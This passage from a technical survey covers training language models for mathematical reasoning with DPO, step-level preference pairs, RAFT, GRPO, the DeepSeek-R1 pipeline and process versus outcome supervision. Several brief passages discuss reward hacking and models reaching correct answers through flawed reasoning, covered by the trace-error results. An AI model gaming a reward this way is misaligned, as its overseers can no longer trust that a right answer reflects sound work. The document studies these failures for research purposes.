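The standard method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training chatbots on human preferences. Developers had previously trained a reward model on those preferences and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both stages with one loss.

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that $y^+$ is preferred to $y^-$:

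$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

It also assumes that the policy should earn a high reward without moving far from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model before training. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. The best policy for this goal is

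$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $S(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log S(x)$$

The last term is the same for both solutions to a problem, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

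$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the correct solution has become since the start of training, and the second measures the same for the wrong one. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss flattens out. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the gradient as a weight multiplied by a term that pushes the probability of the correct solution up and that of the wrong one down. The weight shrinks as the gap between the two logarithms grows, so pairs the model already separates well contribute less to the gradient.

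Suppose the reference model gives solution A a log-probability of −10 and solution C, which is shorter, −9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss before training and after two possible training runs would be:

| | $\log \pi_\theta$(A) | $\log \pi_\theta$(C) | Change in A minus change in C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −9 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First run | −8 | −14 | 2 − (−5) = 7 | 0.403 |
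| Second run | −12 | −19 | −2 − (−10) = 8 | 0.371 |

The second run has the lower loss, but it made the correct solution about seven times less likely ($e^{2} \approx 7.4$). The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both probabilities fall.

### When the correct solution becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use *likelihood displacement* to mean a fall in the preferred answer's probability during preference training. They tested this with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability moved to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In a safety test,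 training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their analysis predicts a larger drop when the model represents the two answers similarly, which is a problem for mathematics. A solution D might begin like A and then make an arithmetic error: "With $b$ boys there are $2b$ girls, so $3b = 24$. Then $b = 6$. So there are 12 girls." If D is paired with A, the identical opening cancels out of the DPO loss because its log-probability is added once and subtracted once. After the values of $b$ differ, both solutions continue with "So there are". Training raises the probability of these words after $b = 8$ and lowers it after $b = 6$. The contexts are so similar that each update partly undoes the other, and if the lowering effect is stronger, A becomes less likely too. Separately sampled solutions seldom have identical openings, so DPO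 can also lower the probability of correct early steps that the wrong solution words slightly differently.

Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, measured this interference and found that the updates from right and wrong solutions opposed each other much more on MATH than on two datasets of shorter texts. The gradients from wrong solutions on MATH were also consistently larger, so the push to lower probabilities tended to outweigh the push to raise them.

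Pang and colleagues counter the fall by adding the SFT loss on the correct solution, divided by its length in tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

They set $\alpha = 1$. If solution A is 40 tokens long, the added term is $8/40 = 0.20$ in the first run above and $12/40 = 0.30$ in the second. The totals are 0.603 and 0.671, so the loss is now lower for the run in which A became more likely.

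"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, formed up to ten pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem, trained on them, and repeated the process with the new model. Each round continued from the previous round's weights, unlike in ReST-EM. For MATH, it used 20 samples and up to 15 pairs per problem.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
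|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| The same, final round (four on GSM8K, three on MATH) | 81.6 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, one round of training that included wrong solutions beat SFT by eight points. On MATH the margin was less than one point, so the likelihood term alone could have produced most of the first-round gain there. Falling likelihood doesn't fully explain plain DPO's poor results. During DPO, the probability of correct solutions fell on GSM8K, but it rose slightly on MATH and accuracy still didn't improve. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the probability also barely rose, yet plain DPO raised accuracy from 77.8% to 82.8%.

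Newer models don't always need the extra likelihood term. In tests by Oh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.8% after SFT, 47.9% after DPO and 45.3% after DPO with the term. The term raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it changed the average by less than 0.2 points, and neither form of DPO beat SFT by as much as a point. Another remedy is to choose different pairs. In Razin and colleagues' safety test, removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding an SFT term.

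### Pairs that differ in one step

Solution D goes wrong only in its second line, so a more precise pair would start there. The hard part is finding the first wrong step. The developer then moves the correct opening into the prompt and compares only what follows, here "Then $b = 8$" against "Then $b = 6$". The loss is still the DPO loss, with the problem plus the shared opening as $x$.

*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to find the first wrong step. The method takes a wrong solution and has a model trained with RFT sample four continuations after each step. The first step from which none of the four reaches the right answer is the "first pit". That step becomes the rejected text, and a correct continuation from just before it becomes the preferred text. The method discards solutions with no pit. The test is rough, because if the model succeeds from a sound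 step 20% of the time, all four continuations will still fail 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). Yet using 8, 16 or 32 continuations didn't improve the trained model.

They varied the design on DeepSeekMath-7B:

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole correct continuation | First pit only | 78.5 | 37.7 |
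| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.7 | 35.8 |
| Whole correct continuation | First pit and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |

Locating the error gained about three points over ordinary DPO, but only when the preferred text ran to the end of the solution and the rejected text stopped at the error. Hwang and colleagues argue that the steps after an error are often logical, so lowering their probability does harm. Compared with SFT, the method improved three 7B models by 10 to 13 points on GSM8K and 2 to 3.5 points on MATH, but those gains include the benefit of RFT.

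*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares single steps, as in the third row of the table. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in a failed solution. The model then samples continuations from the steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer is preferred over the wrong step. GPT-4 or a person can also remove preferred steps that are wrong even though the final answer is right, a filter missing from ordinary pairs, which are checked only by their final answers.

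With 10,000 such pairs, accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 61.7% to 64.7% for Qwen2-72B. Lai and colleagues also compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each. The 7B model scored 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, and the 72B model scored 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. MATH has 5,000 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence for the smaller model is weak.

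The two teams disagree about who should write the corrections. In Lai and colleagues' test on the 7B model, training on GPT-4's corrections gave 55.1% and training on the model's own gave 55.8%. They attribute this to GPT-4's steps being improbable under the model and so hard to learn. Hwang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and got 69.1% on GSM8K when GPT-4 found the errors and wrote the corrections, 68.5% when Mistral did both, and 66.8% when DeepSeekMath did both, although DeepSeekMath was the better solver. GPT-4's more accurate error-finding may have made up for its unfamiliar wording, but these differences are small too.

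Later methods use more of the solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) applies the loss to every step and scores the steps automatically. *CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for first errors explores too few lines of reasoning, and it weights each pair by the estimated difference in value between its two steps.

### V-STaR: wrong solutions for the verifier

Wrong solutions can also be used to train a separate model. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains its solver only on correct solutions, as in RFT, and uses DPO to train a verifier on pairs of right and wrong ones. In each of three rounds, the solver writes 16 solutions per problem. V-STaR adds the correct ones to the solver's training data and all of them to the verifier's. At test time, the system uses best-of-N, scoring each candidate by the probability the verifier assigns to it.

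Hosseini and colleagues report gains of 6 to 17 points on mathematics over earlier self-training and verifier methods. However, the self-training methods gave a single answer, while V-STaR chose among 64. In a fairer comparison, V-STaR also beat majority voting with the same number of samples. On GSM8K, an ORM trained on the same data stopped improving beyond four candidates, while the DPO verifier kept improving up to about 16. The MATH results come from only 150 problems at the easiest level.

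Within 2,000 updates, the DPO verifier had become much better at choosing among candidate solutions, but its accuracy at writing its own had begun to fall. Likelihood displacement would explain this, because a verifier only has to give correct solutions higher probability than wrong ones, while a solver also has to make the correct ones likely enough to generate.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) also used pairs of right and wrong reasoning to train a model to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Training on reasoning that led to correct verdicts gave 67.4% accuracy, no better than the untrained model. DPO on the pairs gave 73.9%.

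### Stored pairs or fresh samples

DPO can run *offline*, on pairs collected once before training. As the model changes, it stops making some of the mistakes in those pairs and may start making others. *Online* training samples new solutions from the current model at every update.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how often to refresh the model that writes the solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on MATH-500 before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. With a refresh at every update, it reached 58.7%, about the same as with GRPO. Refreshing every 10 updates gave 57.2% and every 100 gave 58.9%, differences within the margin of error. Offline DPO therefore achieved a little over half of the gain, and occasional refreshing was enough to achieve the rest. Refreshing less often is also more efficient because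 solutions can be sampled in large batches instead of after each update.

Pang and colleagues' results also support this. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, but a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%. New samples must include wrong solutions to form pairs, however. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because the model answered more questions correctly in every sample. Sampling only from the newest model isn't always best, either. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a 7B model that could run code scored 51.2% on MATH when the samples came from a mixture of models, and 49.5% when they came only from the current one.

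A better loss function may recover some of the accuracy lost by training offline. Oh and colleagues extrapolate from the reference model through the current one to estimate where training is heading. If they estimate that a wrong solution will become very unlikely, their method shrinks that solution's gradient early, before the words it shares with correct solutions lose much probability. Trained on eight stored solutions per MATH problem, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.8% on the seven benchmarks, four points more than with DPO. They report accuracy comparable to GRPO at a fraction of the computing time. The gains over DPO were 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the Llama model still improved little on its score before this training.

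## Reinforcement learning on checked answers, and how it differs from rejection sampling

Developers who sample new solutions at every update can train directly on the answer checker's result as a reward, without forming pairs. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning, and it is more similar to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than readers might expect from the names.

### Fine-tuning on correct samples as a policy gradient

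The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. For a single problem,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and only the probabilities depend on the weights $\theta$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

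This is the *policy gradient*. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes solution $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step. The *Reinforce* algorithm estimates the average by sampling solutions from the current policy.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong solutions contribute nothing to the policy gradient and all correct solutions have equal weight. SFT on the correct solutions updates the model in the same direction, because its loss is $-\log \pi_\theta$. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes RAFT, the small-batch form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as a variant of Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0.

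Suppose the policy writes solution A to the class problem with probability 0.3 and solution B with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 samples, about 400 are correct, and both methods add up the same 400 terms. The policy gradient divides the sum by 1,000, and SFT divides it by 400. On a single problem, this changes only the size of the update, but with many problems it also changes their relative weights. Dividing by each problem's number of correct solutions matches the exact E-step, while dividing by the number of samples gives easy problems more weight, as pooling does in RFT.

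### Samples, baselines and negative weights

The two gradients match only while the samples come from the current policy and incorrect solutions have zero weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, writes the gradients of SFT, RFT, DPO and GRPO as one formula with different samples and weights. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) gives a similar derivation for GRPO, online DPO and SFT. In the table, $p$ is the fraction of a problem's sampled solutions that are correct, and $w$ is the DPO weight, which shrinks as the model separates the preferred solution in a pair from the rejected one.

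| Method | Who writes the solutions | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | usually people or another model | 1 | not used |
| RFT | the model before training | 1 | 0 |
| Online RFT, RAFT | the current model | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | the model before training, or the current one | $w$ | $-w$ |
| Reinforce with rewards of ±1 | the current model | 1 | −1 |
| GRPO | the current model | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ |

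**Fresh samples.** The DeepSeek team compared RFT with online RFT on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two did equally well at first, while the model still resembled the one that had written the stored solutions, but online RFT was clearly better later on. Sampling is slow, so in practice developers usually make several updates on each batch. They correct for the model's drift by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio

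$$s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. *Clipping* stops a token from contributing once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the push. If a token in a correct solution had probability 0.20 and now has 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. With the common limit of 1.2, the token has no further effect until the next batch.

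Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value, because probabilities add up to 1 and so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own solutions is zero. For example, if the model always solves a problem, $J$ can't rise and the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, each sampled solution has a weight of 1 and still contributes to the gradient estimate, and these contributions cancel only over many samples. With a baseline of 1, every contribution is zero.

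Subtracting the average reward as a baseline gives failures a negative weight. For the same reason as before, this doesn't change the expected direction of an update. Rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for failures give exactly twice the expected gradient of rewards of 1 and 0. If training on failures helps or hurts, it must be because real training draws only a few samples per problem, reuses them, or weights problems differently.

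### GRPO

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm for training chatbots by reinforcement learning was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Its baseline comes from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the expected reward at each token. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) dispenses with that network. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and computes each solution's advantage from the rewards in the group:

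$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

It then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \min\big(s_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term keeps the policy near a reference model, as in the derivation of DPO.

Suppose a group of four solutions to the class problem contains solution A, a rewording of A, solution B and solution C. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.433. The three solutions ending in 16 each get an advantage of $0.25/0.433 = +0.58$, and C gets $-0.75/0.433 = -1.73$. Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so the false line "girls are one third of the class" and the sound line $3b = 24$ both get +0.58.

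Over many groups, the more common of two correct-answer solutions gains the most. Take a simplified policy that has one adjustable score per solution and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The policy gradient changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$. If A has probability 0.3, B has probability 0.1, both earn a reward of 1, and $J = 0.4$, that is 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B. A pulls ahead only because it was already more common. If B were more common, it would pull ahead and gradually displace A, even though A is the sound solution.

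Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. One success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, while 15 successes get +0.26 each. In large groups, the total positive weight on a problem is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.30 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.10 for one it solves 1% of the time. The ratio is 3 to 1, compared with 90 to 1 for uncapped RFT. In groups of 16, however, the harder problem yields no correct solution 85% of the time. When all the solutions in a group are wrong, or all are correct, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

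### How close positive-only training comes

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much these differences matter in their paper *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems, with 1,024 problems per iteration and four samples per problem. RAFT++ is RAFT with the ratio and clipping added. The scores below are average percent accuracy on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math (university-level problems).

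| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce, rewards of ±1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ trains only on correct solutions, yet it finished within a point of GRPO on both models. Most of RAFT's deficit came from reusing samples without correction, since adding the importance-sampling ratio and clipping raised its score by 3.8 points on Qwen. Adding the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. Training on wrong solutions in the simplest way, with Reinforce, did not reliably help either, scoring 1.6 points above RAFT on Qwen but 1.7 below it on Llama. Iterative DPO's low score may partly reflect its different codebase.

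RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at the beginning. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of *entropy*, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them rises to 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01, it drops to 0.17, and nearly every sample takes the same path. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models. A model with low entropy seldom tries a new approach, so it stops finding correct solutions it didn't already favour. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on Llama lets unlikely tokens gain more per batch. It kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

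RAFT++ keeps training on problems the model has already mastered, while GRPO skips them. Although the true gradient on these problems is zero, each RAFT++ update favours whichever correct solutions happened to be sampled, so those solutions come up more often in the next batch.

Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats plain Reinforce. When all four samples for a problem fail, each gets a reward of −1, so Reinforce only makes solutions less likely. Dropping these problems raised the training reward on Llama substantially, while dropping only the problems with four correct samples did little. Dropping both kinds, a variant they call Reinforce-Rej, kept entropy steadier. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring problems on which every sample fails.

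One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards also gives every solution to an unsolved problem a weight of zero, yet that change alone didn't raise the reward. These problems do seem to harm plain Reinforce, but that may not explain all of GRPO's advantage.

### Later evidence on negative samples

Yao and colleagues, an overlapping team, got the same near tie on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 49.07% for GRPO and 49.06% for RAFT++ on five benchmarks. On the 1.5B model, GRPO led 38.1% to 36.4%. They then adjusted the number of samples per problem to minimise gradient noise for a fixed total budget. This makes the number roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the problem's success rate, with a penalty that cuts off nearly impossible problems. Without the penalty, and with gradients of equal size, a problem with a 1% success rate gets about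 9.5 times as many samples as one with 90%. On the 1.5B model, this method raised RAFT++ to 39.6%, above ordinary GRPO, and GRPO to 40.4%, so the choice of which problems to sample mattered more than whether training used the failures. On the 7B model, it made training faster but hardly changed final accuracy.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, reach the opposite conclusion and call negative feedback indispensable. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight samples per problem, and averaged accuracy over five English-language mathematics benchmarks:

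| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Reinforce, raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without ratio and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

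On the smallest model, both RAFT and positive-only GRPO collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps. Carrino and colleagues call this reward hacking, but reward hacking raises the reward, and here it fell. The setup may be partly responsible, because their RAFT trains on the highest-ranked solution to each problem, and they don't mention dropping problems on which all eight samples fail. Correctly formatted solutions also earn 0.1 points, so a wrong answer in the right format can become a positive example. A model that solves only 41.5% of GSM8K would produce many such examples.

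On the two larger models, RAFT trails GRPO by little more than a point, which is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' results. Raw-reward Reinforce has no negative weights either, so in theory it should behave much like RAFT, but it scored 14 points higher than RAFT on the smallest model and five points lower on the 1.5B model. Because two nearly equivalent methods differ this much, the table is weak evidence about negative feedback in general.

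Chaudhry compared GRPO with ordinary RFT, which samples only once, and found a much wider gap. On the counting problems, GRPO led by 8.4 points after training on easy problems and by 9.2 after training on mixed ones, with 19,200 samples for each method. RFT used the best of nine settings for each training set, while GRPO used one untuned recipe. Most of GRPO's improvement after training on mixed problems came from hard test problems, where the base model scored 29%, the RFT models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. Limiting RFT to problems with both right and wrong samples, the ones GRPO can learn from, didn't help, so this filtering doesn't explain GRPO's lead here.

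Three rounds of RFT with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO on the subset of 73 problems. The rest could come from GRPO's learning from failures or from its fresher samples, since it sampled from an updated model 300 times and repeated RFT did so only three times. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++, which refreshed its samples at every iteration, came much closer to GRPO. This suggests that fresher samples explain much of the rest.

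*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) does the reverse of RAFT and trains only on failures. It deals with tasks where a check can show that a solution is wrong but can't certify that it is right. The class problem has the same asymmetry if the goal is sound reasoning, because solution C's wrong answer proves that something went wrong, but B's right answer is only weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. In the group of four, such a method would make C less likely and leave A and B alone, so it would never directly reinforce B. Its weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that making C less likely doesn't determine which solutions become more likely, so some of that probability can go to B or to other wrong answers.

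### DeepSeek-R1 and later pipelines

The Chinese company DeepSeek made GRPO widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which combined reinforcement learning with rejection sampling in several stages:

1. DeepSeek ran GRPO directly on its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 samples per question and rewards for a correct answer and the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This model, R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and mixed languages.
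2. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these.
3. They ran GRPO again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
4. They sampled several solutions per problem from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
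5. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data, together with examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
6. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

The fine-tuning set in step 5 had 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 20,519 in science and logic, and 177,812 general. The paper rounds this to 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model was trained on the full set for two epochs. As in STaR and ReST-EM, each round of fine-tuning restarted from the pre-trained model. The reinforcement learning in steps 3 and 6 continued from the fine-tuned weights. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for reasoning tasks, partly because it expected reward hacking. In step 3 it also set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is so loose that clipping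 would seldom apply. This is consistent with Carrino and colleagues' finding that GRPO can work without clipping.

Solutions selected this way also helped other models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, compared with 47.0% when it was instead trained directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Much of the difference must come from the stronger model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show that rejection sampling is the better method for a model learning from its own solutions.

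Three specialised models from 2026 combine the two methods in different ways, though they are weak evidence of what developers of large general-purpose models do. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, follows DeepSeek's order: reinforcement learning, rejection sampling with four solutions per question, fine-tuning from a clean checkpoint, and reinforcement learning again. Its developers also favour questions whose retained solutions agree, to exclude lucky guesses. This preference would not exclude solution B, which reaches the same answer as A, 16, and it probably makes easy questions a larger share of the data.

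*EmbodiedMind* (2026) uses rejection sampling before reinforcement learning. It keeps questions that the model sometimes gets right, adds some that it always gets right, and drops those it never gets right. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting model, tries each method alone and also rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. A solution enters its fine-tuning set only if the answer is correct and the server's records show that the model called the tool the question requires. The second condition is a simple check on how the model reached its answer, and it excludes correct guesses made without calling the tool.

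## Step labels from human annotators: process against outcome supervision

An answer checker can't distinguish solution A from solution B, because both end in 16, so someone has to read the steps. In two early studies, researchers paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions and compared training on those labels with training on final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K and found that both kinds of supervision led to about the same number of right answers. Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH and found a clear advantage for step labels.

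### The DeepMind comparison on GSM8K

Uesato's team at DeepMind trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. For pure outcome supervision, they put five worked examples in the prompt and ran the STaR loop, which they call final-answer RL, with 96 solutions per training problem. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which provide a correct example of every step. With majority voting over 96 samples, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the test problems wrong and the process-trained model got 22.3% wrong. Outcome supervision gave nearly the same accuracy with much less human work, because a final answer is only one to four tokens long, while a written solution is hundreds of tokens long.

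The team collected step labels separately, to train a PRM. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake is a false statement, or a step that the writer would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. Solution D, which sets up $3b = 24$ and then concludes that $b = 6$, would get the labels correct, incorrect, incorrect. After removing the work of unreliable annotators, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To focus the annotators on hard cases, the team had chosen only problems on which the SFT model's majority answer was wrong.

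*Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems for which the system's solution contains at least one wrong step. If a system answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and 8 of those 80 solutions contain a wrong step, its final-answer error is 20% and its trace error is 10%. To estimate trace error, two raters checked solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each system. In the table, "prompt" means the model started from the five-example prompt and never trained on the human-written solutions.

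| Training | How the system chose among 96 samples | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, final-answer RL | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompt, final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT, final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
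| Prompt, RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT, RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They report a trace error of 12.4% as the best result for RL directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Their own table only partly supports this comparison, because a model trained first on human solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%. The 12.4% figure is therefore the best result only for models that never trained on human solutions.

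The step labels also contributed little. For the SFT model, choosing solutions with an ORM instead of a majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and using a PRM instead of the ORM cut it only to 3.5%. Most of the improvement came from the human-written solutions and from using a reward model of either kind.

One published false positive involves a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model divided 30 by 10 and wrote that there were 3 boys. It then repeated variations of "there are 3 times as many girls as boys" for ten lines, went back to 30 boys without explanation, and reached the correct total of 123 children.

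### How well the raters agreed

The ranges in the table show how much trace error depends on the rater. The lower figure includes only solutions in which both raters found a wrong step, and the higher figure includes those in which either did. For the comparison between 12.4% and 3.8%, this gives about 4 flawed solutions in 200 against 1 if both raters had to agree, and about 46 against 14 if one was enough. The process-based method has fewer flawed solutions on either count, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

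The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of these solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, where raters had to find the first wrong step, it was 0.915. The team's explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually has an obvious mistake, while flaws in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. One of the five false positives the team published failed only because of a blank line before the answer, and they considered that solution correct.

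### An ORM that agreed with the step labels

In the DeepMind experiment, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time, averaged over all steps in the validation set. This is surprising because an ORM is trained only on final-answer labels.

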